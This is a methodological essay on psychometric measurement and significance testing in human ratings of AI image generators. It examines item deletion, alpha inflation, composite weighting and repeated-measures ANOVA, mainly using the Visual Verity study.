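Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, followed this order closely. They gave 14 items to a pilot group of 127 people, used 68 interviews to refine the wording, and put all 14 items into the main survey. They required each item to have a main loading of at least 0.40, second loadings below 0.30 and a gap of at least 0.20 between the two. They used the first wave of 455 people to choose the items and a separate wave of 479 to test the ten that remained.

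Even this process may have narrowed the scale. The researchers started with five topics, including integrity, which they defined as truthfulness and non-deception. Integrity is not one of the final scale's three dimensions, which cover capability, responsiveness and transparency.

### The two deletions in Visual Verity

Aziz and colleagues removed two items, IQ4G ("The image has no visible artifacts or distortions") and CQ4M ("The image misses some details mentioned in the caption"). They attribute both deletions to cross-loadings in a note under their loadings table, but the note does not include the items' loadings or the cut-off.

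The loadings of the other items don't reveal the rule either. All thirteen have a value of at least 0.49 on a second factor, so a limit of 0.30 on the published values would have removed the whole questionnaire. But those values are correlations between items and factors, and such limits normally apply to direct loadings. For two factors that correlate at $\phi$, the direct loading on the second is

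$$\lambda_2 = \frac{s_2 - \phi s_1}{1 - \phi^2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the item's correlations with the two factors. Leaving alignment aside and supposing that photorealism and quality correlate at 0.6, the lighting item's 0.799 and 0.636 become direct loadings of 0.65 and 0.24. The texture item's second loading is also 0.24. On these assumptions, both would pass a limit of 0.30.

IQ4G and CQ4M may have been far worse than these two items or only slightly worse. Without their loadings, readers cannot check the decision.

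A cross-loading would also be unsurprising for IQ4G, because a question about flaws should be related to both constructs. A melted hand, for example, makes a picture both worse and less like a photograph. Kamali et al. (2025) examine, among other questions, how artifacts relate to photorealism in images from diffusion models. If the two are closely related, the cross-loading reflects how pictures go wrong rather than a badly written item.

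Aziz and colleagues deleted questions after analyzing only camera and DALL-E pictures. IQ4G might have behaved differently if the set had included GLIDE's pictures.

### What the image quality score no longer covers

The four remaining quality items cover sharpness, colour, resolution and general satisfaction. A picture of a woman with six fingers on one hand can score well on the first three. The extra finger may lower the satisfaction score somewhat, but a rater who likes the picture overall may not mark it down for that. In their discussion of the questionnaire, the researchers still list the absence of distortions among the things it evaluates.

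This affects the most surprising result in the study, in which three generators beat photographs on image quality. If $g$ is the photographs' lead over a generator on the four-item score and $d$ is their lead on IQ4G, the lead on a five-item score would be

$$\frac{4g + d}{5}$$

The photographs score lower, so $g$ is negative, and the scores are equal when $d$ is four times the deficit. The table compares that threshold with the photographs' lead in photorealism, which gives a rough idea of how large a lead might be.

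| Generator | Its lead over photographs in quality | Lead photographs would need on IQ4G to draw level | Photographs' lead in photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.34 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.41 | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

If the photographs led on IQ4G by as much as they did in photorealism, they would overtake Stable Diffusion but still trail both versions of DALL-E. The result for Stable Diffusion therefore depends more on the deletion than the results for DALL-E do.

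The photographs may not have scored higher than the generated pictures on IQ4G. At 299 by 299 pixels, raters could easily have missed small flaws in the generated pictures, even ones that cameras don't produce, such as extra fingers. They could also have counted blur, compression or lines bent by the lens as distortion in the photographs. In that case, restoring the item would widen the generators' lead. The direction and size of the effect are unknown without the deleted answers.

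*Towards a unified evaluation framework* (Aziz, Rehman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, states that its data and code are in a public repository. If the repository includes the answers to IQ4G, anyone can calculate $d$ and settle the question.

### Why reverse-worded items misbehave

CQ4M was the only reverse-worded item in Visual Verity, and such items often fail for reasons unrelated to their subject. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes a questionnaire whose reverse-scored items formed a separate factor. The researchers attributed this to the question format and removed all of those items. Their final scale kept 20 of the 49 items.

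Such a factor can arise because some raters overlook the negative word or agree with every statement. After recoding, their scores are too low on every reverse-worded item. This shared error makes the reverse-worded items correlate with each other, so the factor analysis produces a factor that reflects how raters read the items more than what they think about the topic.

A questionnaire with one reverse-worded item can't produce a factor in this way, but misreading still weakens the item. Suppose a share $p$ of raters answers CQ4M as if it were positively worded. If answers centre on neutral, this misreading multiplies the recoded item's correlation with any other variable by $1 - 2p$. If one rater in five misreads the item, a correlation of 0.90 with the alignment factor falls to 0.54, and a correlation of 0.50 with another factor falls to 0.30.

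Misreading alone therefore looks more like a low loading than a cross-loading, because it reduces both loadings by the same proportion. But this also narrows the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.24, so a researcher who requires a gap of at least 0.30 would record a cross-loading.

The alternative is that CQ4M measures something real that the other items miss. A picture can suit its caption in general and still lack one object, so omissions might be a separate construct. Three checks would help to tell the explanations apart:

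- **Reword the item positively.** One group of raters sees CQ4M and another sees "The image shows every detail mentioned in the caption." If the new version fits in with the other alignment items, the wording was to blame. If it also stands apart, omissions probably do form a separate construct.
- **Average over raters.** If about the same share of raters misreads the item for every picture, the pictures' average scores on CQ4M are squeezed together but stay in the right order. They should then line up with the averages on the other alignment items, given enough raters. A separate construct would put some pictures out of line.
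- **Count the omissions.** Researchers can list the objects in each caption and check which are missing. If CQ4M follows that count more closely than the other items do, it contains information worth keeping.

It would also help to count the raters who agreed both that a picture "perfectly aligns" with its caption and that it misses some details. Few people could mean both, so a large number would suggest misreading.

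### How deletion can inflate alpha

A rise in Cronbach's alpha after an item is deleted is weak evidence that the item was bad. The four alignment items kept in Visual Verity had an alpha of 0.925 in the exploratory step. By the standardised formula, adding a fifth item would lower alpha unless it correlated at about 0.65 or more with each of the others. An item that correlated at 0.45 would lower alpha to 0.90, though 0.45 is a respectable correlation for a question on a different aspect of alignment. A researcher who deletes whatever lowers alpha will therefore tend to remove items that add content and keep items that repeat each other.

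Chance can also make a shortened questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Suppose three items all truly correlate at 0.5, and a researcher with 50 respondents keeps the two that correlate most strongly in the sample. That pair will show a correlation of about 0.57 on average, because the researcher tends to pick a pair whose correlation was raised by chance. Its alpha will appear to be 0.73, but with new respondents it would be about 0.67. Since all three items together have a true alpha of 0.75, the deletion seems to lower alpha by 0.02 when it really lowers it by 0.08. With 200 respondents, the pair's alpha would appear to be 0.70, closer to its true value.

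Kopalle and Lehmann (1997) simulated this effect in *Alpha Inflation?* and found that it can be substantial. It is larger when the sample is smaller, when researchers keep a smaller fraction of the original items, and when the items vary more in how closely they truly relate to the scale.

By these criteria, deleting two items probably caused little inflation in Visual Verity, because it kept thirteen of its fifteen items and had 200 participants. *Measuring Love Toward AI* is at greater risk of inflation because it started with 51 items and kept only the four with the highest loadings on each factor. This favours items that loaded highly by chance and items that are similar to each other.

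Choosing which items to delete can also affect which generator wins. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, point out that ten items allow 1,023 different sum scores, one for each subset a researcher might add up. Five items allow 31. Researchers who try several subsets and publish one may find a significant difference that the full scale wouldn't show. This can happen without intent to mislead, because each deletion may seem sensible by itself. Flake and Fried therefore recommend setting rules in advance for removing items.

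Aziz and colleagues disclosed both deletions, and nothing suggests they made them to favour a generator. But if anyone in the exploratory step also took part in the comparison, some answers may have influenced both which questions were kept and which generator scored highest.

### When a shorter scale is better

Removing an item can improve a questionnaire. *Results on the Standard Error of the Coefficient Alpha Index of Reliability* reports that poor items, or items that measure several things, make estimates of reliability less precise. Shorter questionnaires also take raters less time. Raters in Visual Verity each judged five pictures, so removing two items would save each of them ten of 75 answers, and the researchers could use that time for another picture.

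These benefits justify a deletion if the remaining items still cover everything in the construct's definition and the shorter scale holds up with new people. CQ4M nearly meets the first condition. Raters who notice a missing object can still disagree that the picture "perfectly aligns" with its caption or that its elements correspond to the scene, so the remaining items still cover missing objects.

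Removing IQ4G, however, leaves no item about flaws. The researchers had good reasons to drop its awkward wording, but not its topic, because sharpness and freedom from flaws can both matter to a buyer even if the two don't go together. A replacement could be "How much do visible flaws, such as melted or extra body parts, spoil this image?", with options from "not at all" to "completely". If the answers are related to both photorealism and quality, the researchers can leave the question out of both averages and report it separately.

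### What to report

Readers need the wording of every original item to see what a scale has lost. Lau and colleagues print items that they dropped in the last round of refinement, with a reason for each. They dropped "I often wonder if AI responses are biased in any way" because it didn't fall under the dimension they had written it for. With the wording in print, readers who consider bias central to critical thinking about AI can see that the scale no longer covers it.

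The report should also state the removal rule, when the researchers chose it, and the loadings of the dropped items on every factor. *AI Across Borders* reports loadings for all 18 of its items on its single factor. The three it dropped had loadings of 0.221, 0.168 and −0.047, well below the limit of 0.30, so there is little reason to dispute their removal. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* gives a loading for each of twelve items removed in its exploratory analysis. Nine are above 0.40, so most would have been kept under the limit that Lai and colleagues used, judged on their main loading alone. Readers may still prefer the stricter limit, but they can see how many removals depend on it.

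*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (2026) uses the phrase "low loadings or substantial cross-loadings" for five dropped items together. This is less helpful because the two faults have different causes, so each item needs its own explanation. Flake and Fried also ask researchers to say whether they changed a scale before or after collecting the data.

Papers should report their main results both with and without the dropped items. Visual Verity would need two more rows in its table of loadings and a second set of means for quality and alignment, with CQ4M recoded. If restoring IQ4G to the score put photographs ahead of Stable Diffusion, readers would know that the ranking depended on that one question about flaws.

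## Reading answers question by question and as a combined score

Aziz and colleagues report the percentage of answers for each option on each of the thirteen questions they kept. Readers can use these percentages to recalculate the composite scores, see which questions account for a difference between two generators, and see how widely the answers varied.

### From percentages to a mean and a spread

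For DALL-E 3's pictures, the answers to "The image looks like a photograph of a real scene" were:

| Strongly agree (5) | Somewhat agree (4) | Neither (3) | Somewhat disagree (2) | Strongly disagree (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 13% | 5% | 12% | 44% |

The mean is each option's value multiplied by its share, added up:

$$\bar x = 5(0.26) + 4(0.13) + 3(0.05) + 2(0.12) + 1(0.44) = 2.65$$

The variance is the mean of the squared values minus the square of the mean:

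$$s^2 = 25(0.26) + 16(0.13) + 9(0.05) + 4(0.12) + 1(0.44) - 2.65^2 = 9.95 - 7.02 = 2.93$$

Its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.71.

Only 5 percent of answers were in the middle of the scale, while 70 percent were at one of the two ends. The mean of 2.65, slightly on the negative side of neutral, therefore makes the answers look milder than they were.

A standard deviation is hard to judge by itself because the ends of the scale limit it. If a picture averages 4.9, nearly everyone must have answered 5. For a mean of $m$ on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance is

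$$s^2_{\max} = (5 - m)(m - 1)$$

which occurs when all the answers are 1s and 5s. At 2.65 the limit is 3.88, so DALL-E 3's answers had about three quarters of the variance they could have had. Answers spread evenly over all five options would have half.

Hossfeld and colleagues, who study how people rate the quality of video and other online services, proposed in 2011 that the variance stays at a roughly fixed share of this limit within one kind of test. The spread would then follow from the mean and add little to it. On Visual Verity's photograph question, the share varies a good deal:

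| Source | Answers at either end | Standard deviation | Share of the largest possible variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 53% | 1.13 | 47% |
| DALL-E 2 | 51% | 1.45 | 58% |
| GLIDE | 63% | 1.38 | 62% |
| Stable Diffusion | 60% | 1.63 | 68% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70% | 1.71 | 75% |

A mean near the middle therefore does not fully explain DALL-E 3's wide spread. This is only a rough test, because the proposal is about ratings of one thing at a time and each row here pools ratings of twenty pictures.

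Because of rounding, some sets of percentages add up to 99 or 101. Dividing by 100 anyway changes a mean by at most 0.05. A variance is more sensitive, so it is better to divide by the sum of the printed percentages, as the table does for DALL-E 2.

### Divided raters or uneven pictures

The pooled percentages could reflect either of two situations. Viewers may have disagreed about each of DALL-E 3's twenty pictures, with some seeing a photograph and others an obvious fake. Or they may have largely agreed about each picture, with some pictures looking like photographs and others like illustrations.

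The total variance is the sum of a part for each explanation:

$$s^2_{\text{total}} = s^2_{\text{between picture means}} + \overline{s^2}_{\text{within pictures}}$$

The 2.93 points would be entirely within pictures if every picture had the same split of answers, and entirely between pictures if viewers agreed completely about each one. Separating the two parts requires a table with one row of percentages for each picture.

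Even in such a table, chance would cause some of the variation between the picture means. With 17 or 18 raters per picture, twenty equally divisive pictures would mostly have means between 1.8 and 3.5. Several means above 4.5 and several near 1 would be good evidence that the pictures differed.

When a generator's pictures vary in how real they look, a user can make several and keep the one that looks real. This works less well when viewers disagree about the same picture, because some of the audience will reject whichever one the user picks.

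Differences in style between the pictures are probably at least part of the explanation. One caption, "A bowl full of marshmallows, chocolate, and other delicious treats", doesn't ask for a photograph. If a generator produced photographic pictures for some captions like this and illustrations for others, it would get answers at both ends of the scale. This is a guess without the figures for each picture.

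A breakdown by rater would help too. Each person judged five pictures, so researchers could check whether raters who rejected a DALL-E 3 picture also gave low scores to the other four. If so, part of the spread comes from strict raters and has little to do with DALL-E 3.

### Bar charts, top boxes and medians

A stacked bar chart shows each generator as a bar of the same length, divided into five coloured segments, one for each option. On the photograph question, DALL-E 3's bar would have long segments at both ends and a very short one in the middle. A chart of means with error bars would hide this pattern. Some charts line up the bars on the neutral option, with agreement to the right and disagreement to the left. This makes total agreement easy to compare, but the outermost segments start at different places, so it helps to print the percentages on them.

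A top-box share reduces the answers to one number, the percentage of people who chose the best option. A top-two-box share adds the next option. Either can favour a different source than the mean does, as the answers about overall satisfaction with the picture show:

| | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neither | Somewhat disagree | Strongly disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 30% | 32% | 19% | 15% | 5% | 3.70 |
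| DALL-E 2 | 36% | 28% | 13% | 15% | 9% | 3.70 |

DALL-E 2 and the photographs tie on mean score, but DALL-E 2's top-box share is six points higher, and the photographs have fewer dissatisfied viewers (20 percent against 24). An advertiser who needs some people to love a picture might care about the top-box share, while a publisher who wants to avoid complaints might look at the share of dissatisfied viewers.

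A top-box share also discards a lot of information, since it treats "somewhat agree" and "strongly disagree" alike. With about 350 answers per source, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the answers are independent, so DALL-E 2's six-point lead could easily be due to chance. Researchers should decide which answers to count before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick the cutoff that favours their generator.

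In *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) recommend summarising the answers to single questions with medians, modes or percentages. They reviewed 135 papers on programs that write text. Of the 37 that used Likert scales, only one combined the questions into a score, and the rest analysed each question separately.

Amidei and colleagues argue that averaging one person's answers to a questionnaire is justified because that person probably reads the options the same way throughout. Averaging one question over many people is harder to defend, because two people may not see the same distance between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to a generator's composite score, which is averaged over many people too.

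With only five answer options, a median can miss large differences. On the photograph question, the median answer is "somewhat agree" for the photographs, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, although their means are 4.12, 3.63 and 3.28. Printing the percentages for each answer next to the mean avoids having to choose between the mean and the median.

### Which questions produce a difference

DALL-E 2 scores 0.33 points higher than the photographs on the four-item image quality score. Its lead is 0.38 on sharpness, 0.77 on colour, 0.18 on resolution and zero on overall satisfaction. The colour question accounts for 58 percent of the combined lead, which would fall to 0.19 without it.

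That question asks whether the colours are "vibrant and lifelike". Aziz and colleagues also measured the colours directly, and DALL-E 2's pictures were on average more saturated than the photographs (87 against 72) and brighter (150 against 132). The raters may therefore have been rewarding strong colours rather than accurate ones. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion's pictures were less saturated than the photographs, at 65, and still scored 3.94 on the question, if the printed percentages are right. Those percentages are identical to the ones printed for Stable Diffusion's sharpness, which may be a copying error.

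When rating the photographs, 19 percent of viewers strongly disagreed on the colour question, compared with 3 to 6 percent on the other three quality questions. A few dull or black-and-white photographs among the twenty could explain this. If so, DALL-E 2's lead on colour depends partly on which photographs the researchers picked.

Readers can also check an explanation against the answers to single questions. Aziz and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3 scored low on photorealism because its higher resolution may lead it to generate unrealistic scenes. They cite the 37 percent of participants who strongly disagreed that they could easily imagine seeing its pictures in the real world. But a larger share, between 38 and 44 percent, strongly disagreed on each of the other four photorealism questions.

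That comparison isn't quite fair either, because some statements are easier to agree with than others. The photographs scored highest on this one. It is better to compare the generators with each other on the same question:

| Question | Photographs | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2's lead over DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 4.12 | 3.63 | 2.65 | 0.98 |
| Plausible scene | 4.29 | 3.84 | 2.85 | 0.99 |
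| Detail | 4.08 | 3.55 | 2.77 | 0.78 |
| Texture | 3.97 | 3.43 | 2.60 | 0.83 |
| Lighting | 3.85 | 3.66 | 2.86 | 0.80 |

DALL-E 3 trails by a wide margin on every question. It is about as far behind on plausibility as on overall impression, so these answers give little reason to single out implausible scenes as the cause. GLIDE is harder to include in this comparison because its printed plausibility column seems to contain a misprint.

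### Symptoms and ingredients

Adding up the answers to several questions can make sense for two reasons. The answers may all reflect one underlying thing, as fever, cough and aching muscles are all symptoms of flu, or they may be parts of a total, as the prices of bread, rent and petrol are parts of a consumer price index. Psychometricians call the first case reflective measurement and the second formative measurement.

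Symptoms should rise and fall together because they have a common cause, so factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha are suitable tests of a symptom scale. Dropping one symptom from the scale does little harm if several others remain. Some symptoms follow the underlying cause more closely than others, so how much each should count has to be estimated from data.

The items in an index don't need to correlate. In a price index, rents can rise while petrol gets cheaper, so a low alpha isn't a fault. But removing rent would change what the index measures. Correlations also can't determine how much each item should count, so someone has to decide that based on what the total is for.

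Visual Verity's photorealism questions mix the two. "The image looks like a photograph of a real scene" is about the overall impression, while the questions on texture and lighting cover some of the things that create it. In the study, the five answers correlated strongly enough for a plain average to work under either reading. But a picture can be sharp and match its caption while looking nothing like a photograph, so an average of photorealism, image quality and text-image alignment is an index, and its weights are a value judgement.

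### The dispute over adding up answers

Even for symptoms, psychometricians disagree about whether simple addition is good enough. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding or averaging answers relies on assumptions. Both methods rank people the same way as a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance. Researchers often validate a questionnaire with a model that lets the loadings differ, then score it as if they were equal. McNeish and Wolf argue that evidence for the first model doesn't support the scores from the second.

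They illustrate the problem with six mental tests that 301 pupils took in a study from 1939. Two pupils each have a total of 28:

| | Paragraphs | Sentences | Word meaning | Addition | Counting dots | Letters | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.43 |
| Pupil B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | −0.88 |

A factor score weights each test by how closely it relates to the common factor. The three verbal tests had loadings of about 0.8 and the three speed tests about 0.2, so pupil A's factor score is well above average and pupil B's is well below.

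The example is weak evidence against adding scores in general. The six tests measure two abilities, verbal skill and speed, and a model with one factor fits them badly however it weights them. When McNeish and Wolf treat the two groups of tests as separate scales, simple sums account for 99 percent of the variance in the verbal factor scores and 96 percent in the speed factor scores. The serious mistake was to combine the two abilities in one total. McNeish and Wolf add that even at 96 percent, pupils with the same sum can differ by about half a standard deviation in their factor scores, which could matter if a cut-off decides who gets treatment.

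The main objection came from Keith Widaman and William Revelle. *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference* (Gilbert, 2025) summarises their view that sums are often adequate for research as long as the items measure a single thing. Sums also have a practical advantage over factor weights. The weights vary with the sample, so two studies that use the same questionnaire may calculate their scores differently.

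In *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* (2024), Widaman and Revelle accuse McNeish of misrepresenting several of their claims. McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, reports no major disagreement with a recent mathematical defence of sum scores, but asks whether they will improve research practice. Part of the dispute is therefore about researchers' habits, because addition is so easy that they may never check what they are adding.

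Readers can test how much the weights affect comparisons between image generators. With standardised answers, the usual factor weight for an item is proportional to $\lambda/(1 - \lambda^2)$, where $\lambda$ is its loading. Visual Verity's published loadings give the overall impression and detail questions a weight of 5.2 each, lighting 4.2, texture 4.0 and plausibility 2.7, so the first two would count almost twice as much as plausibility. Yet applying these weights to the question means changes the photorealism scores of the photographs, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 by less than 0.02, because the questions give such similar results.

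### When the weights decide the winner

Weights matter far more once an average combines different constructs. The equal-weight averages that put DALL-E 2 just ahead of its rivals are one of several reasonable ways to combine Visual Verity's three scores:

| Rule | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three constructs | 3.55 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Average of all thirteen questions | 3.56 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
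| Average of quality and alignment only | 3.51 | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Lowest of the three constructs | 3.11 | 2.75 | 3.22 |

Each of the three generators ranks first under at least one rule. Someone who illustrates children's books doesn't need photorealism and would prefer DALL-E 3. Taking the lowest score suits a buyer who will reject a picture for any serious fault, and it favours Stable Diffusion, whose scores are neither very high nor very low. In the second row, photorealism counts slightly more than the other constructs only because it has five questions and they have four each, but this is enough to erase DALL-E 3's lead over Stable Diffusion.

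A reader can also work out the weights at which the order changes. If photorealism has a weight of $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, DALL-E 3 leads when $w$ is below about 0.26. Above that, DALL-E 2 leads, and above 0.38 Stable Diffusion also scores higher than DALL-E 3. Giving these thresholds is more helpful than defending one set of weights, because readers can compare the thresholds with their own priorities.

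Even when the constructs are weighted equally, photorealism has the most effect on the ranking of these three generators and quality the least, because their scores differ by up to 0.88 on photorealism, 0.54 on alignment and 0.25 on quality.

Researchers sometimes correct for this by rescaling each construct so that the worst generator gets 0 and the best gets 1. This puts DALL-E 3 ahead of DALL-E 2, by 0.67 to 0.57. But adding GLIDE, whose scores are far below the others, puts DALL-E 2 ahead by 0.88 to 0.82, even though the ratings of the two leading generators haven't changed. Fixed weights on the original five-point scale avoid this problem.

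### A current benchmark with an equal-weight composite

*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,600 samples that tests how well generators produce pictures containing a lot of text, such as posters, slides and menus. Software gives each picture four scores from 0 to 100, for the shapes of the letters, the accuracy of the text, its layout and style, and whether the picture conveys the right meaning. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues report the plain average of the four as a composite beside the separate scores, because the composite alone could hide different kinds of failure.

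Two of the nine generators show why this is useful. With English prompts, they scored:

| | Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Text accuracy | 55.6 | 53.1 |
| Layout and style | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Meaning | 73.8 | 80.4 |
| Composite | 79.7 | 80.0 |

The composites are slightly higher than the averages of the four rows because they include only pictures with all four scores. Z-Image-Turbo and Boogu nearly tie overall, but Z-Image-Turbo leads by nearly seven points on meaning, while Boogu does better on accuracy and layout. Based on the four separate scores, Boogu would lead overall if meaning counted for less than about 14 percent of the total.

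The meaning score is itself a weighted composite, so the combined score involves two layers of judgement about what matters. Within the meaning score, statements of fact in the text count for 45 percent, the fit between text and image and the logic of the scene for 20 percent each, the purpose of the picture for 10 percent, and the way text sits on physical objects for 5 percent. When one of these doesn't apply to a picture, the other weights increase to make up the difference.

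An average also lets high scores on some questions offset a failure that ruins the picture. In a smaller check of Boogu's output, 21 pictures scored at least 90 for letter shapes, but 15 of them contained a readable wrong word or value, or attached a fact to the wrong thing. One chart listed brown rice as both 43 and 37 percent. For a menu or a safety notice, the share of pictures without any serious error may be a better main result to report than an average.

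To check the combined score against human judgement, Zhaoqianqian and colleagues had six graduate students rate 900 pictures on the same four qualities, from 1 to 5. The human and software rankings of the nine generators correlated at 0.983 and differed only by one swap of neighbours. This is good evidence that the software scores the four qualities much as people do, but it doesn't support the equal weights, because the researchers weighted the human ratings equally too. Testing the weights would require asking people which pictures they would use.

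### The cost of relying on one question

Random error affects single questions more than composite scores. Gilbert used simulations and data from ten randomised trials to examine how this error affects comparisons between groups. Measurement error was the main problem, with a larger effect than the choice between equal and unequal item weights.

The error doesn't bias a difference between two raw means, but it does shrink a standardised difference, which researchers get by dividing by the standard deviation. Random error inflates the standard deviation, so a true standardised difference $d$ appears as

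$$d_{\text{observed}} = d\sqrt{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of the score. Visual Verity's photorealism questions correlate at about 0.73 on average, which is a fair estimate of one question's reliability in this narrow sense. The five together have an alpha of 0.93. A true difference of 0.50 standard deviations would appear as 0.43 with one question and 0.48 with all five. Dividing by $\sqrt{\rho}$ corrects the estimate. Gilbert notes that factor scores need the correction as well, because they also contain measurement error.

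The loss of precision is just as modest. If $k$ equally variable questions have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the variance of their average is the variance of one question multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + (k - 1)\bar r}{k}$$

If five questions correlate at 0.73, the variance of their average is 0.78 times that of a single question. A study with only one photorealism question would need about 28 percent more raters to estimate a generator's mean equally well, but it would collect far fewer answers in total. If the questions correlated at only 0.30, the single-question study would need 2.3 times as many raters. A study meant only to rank generators may therefore do better with one well-written question and more pictures, while a study meant to explain why a generator scores badly needs several questions.

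Adding more raters can't fix a badly worded question. If "vibrant" leads people to reward strong colours, a thousand raters will give a more precise score with the same bias. Averaging four questions reduces the effect of that bias to a quarter, but a study that asks only about colour has the full effect in its result.

Reading every question separately also creates many chances to find a difference that isn't there. Thirteen questions and ten pairs of sources make 130 comparisons. If no two sources really differed, a 5 percent significance level would produce six or seven apparent differences on average. Researchers can guard against this by naming the questions their conclusion will depend on before they collect answers, and by treating differences on the other questions as ideas to test in a later study.

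## Testing differences between several generators

Even if two generators were equally good, their average scores would almost always differ a little, because each study uses only some of the possible raters and pictures. A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Five generators make ten pairs to compare, so most studies first test all the means together with an analysis of variance (ANOVA) and then compare pairs with a post hoc test.

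### The F ratio and what pairing removes

Suppose four raters each score one picture from each of three generators, with these invented results:

| | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Rater 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The squared distances of the twelve scores from the overall mean of 3 add up to 16. The squared distances of the generators' means from 3 account for $4 \times (1 + 0 + 1) = 8$ of that, which leaves 8 unexplained.

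A one-way ANOVA treats the twelve scores as if twelve different people had given them. It divides each part by its degrees of freedom, the number of values that can vary independently, which are 2 for three generators and 9 for the rest. The F ratio is the first result divided by the second:

$$F = \frac{8/2}{8/9} = 4.5$$

If the generators were equally good, F would usually be close to 1. A value of 4.5 or more would occur by chance 4.4 percent of the time.

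A repeated-measures ANOVA takes into account that the same four people rated all three generators. Their means of 4, 3, 3 and 2 account for $3 \times (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 6$ of the unexplained 8 points, which reflects only how strict each rater is. That leaves 2 points with 6 degrees of freedom, so

$$F = \frac{8/2}{2/6} = 12$$

and p falls to 0.008, although the scores haven't changed.

The benefit depends on how consistent raters are. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person and $n$ is the number of raters, the difference between two generators' means has a variance of

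$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{n}$$

If raters' scores for generators A and B have a correlation of 0.3, pairing the scores by rater removes 30 percent of the variance in the estimated difference. Pairing removes only the variation from some raters being stricter overall, so a rater who likes A's style but not B's still adds noise to the comparison.

### Sphericity

The repeated-measures F test uses a single error term for all the generators. Its p-value is accurate only if the differences between two generators' scores have the same variance across raters for every pair, a condition called sphericity. In the example, this variance is 0.83 for A minus B and for B minus C, but 0.33 for A minus C.

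The Greenhouse-Geisser correction measures the violation with a number called epsilon:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_i\right)^2}{(k - 1)\sum \lambda_i^2}$$

$k$ is the number of generators, and the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the scores along $k - 1$ uncorrelated directions, after subtracting each rater's own mean. Epsilon is 1 under sphericity and can fall as low as $1/(k - 1)$. Researchers multiply both degrees of freedom by epsilon. In the example, the two variances are 0.50 and 0.17, so epsilon is 0.8. The correction leaves F at 12 but raises p from 0.008 to 0.015.

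Image studies often violate sphericity because a very weak generator's scores bunch together at the bottom of the scale, while a generator that viewers disagree about gets scores at both ends.

### Comparing pairs

A significant F test shows that at least one mean differs from the others, but not which one. Testing all ten pairs of five generators at the 5 percent level, without correction, is an unreliable way to find out, because it would produce at least one false positive about 29 percent of the time even if all five were equally good.

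Tukey's honestly significant difference test, or HSD, allows for this by considering the largest gap that chance would produce among all the means. A difference is significant if it exceeds

$$q\sqrt{\frac{MS_{\text{error}}}{n}}$$

where $MS_{\text{error}}$ is the denominator of F and $q$ comes from a table. For five sources and hundreds of raters, $q$ is 3.86. Adding this amount to the observed difference and subtracting it gives a confidence interval, and all ten intervals contain the true differences in 95 percent of studies.

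Holm's method starts from separate paired tests. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m - 1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. In the example, A against C has a p-value of 0.006, below the first limit of 0.017. The other two pairs both have p-values of 0.12, above the second limit of 0.025, so only A and C differ significantly.

Tukey's test gives confidence intervals for the differences between generators as well as testing their significance, but in a repeated-measures study it assumes sphericity. Paired tests with Holm's correction estimate variation separately for each pair, so they are safer when one generator's scores are much more spread out than another's.

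### Visual Verity's photorealism result

Aziz and colleagues used a repeated-measures ANOVA for photorealism and report a significant result (F = 173.16, p < 0.0001). All ten pairs then differed significantly in Tukey's test. The smallest gap was 0.32, between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion (p = 0.0092), and the largest was 2.02, between the photographs and GLIDE.

The five published means have a variance of 0.618. In a repeated-measures ANOVA, F is $n$ times that variance divided by the error variance, so

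$$\frac{MS_{\text{error}}}{n} = \frac{0.618}{173.16} = 0.0036$$

The Tukey intervals extend about 0.27 on either side of each difference. Solving Tukey's formula for the same quantity gives

$$\frac{MS_{\text{error}}}{n} = \left(\frac{0.27}{3.86}\right)^2 = 0.0049$$

The two should be equal, but the second is 1.37 times the first. Rounding of the intervals could lower that ratio only to about 1.32. The number of raters can't explain the difference either, provided both tests used the same people, because $n$ is on both sides.

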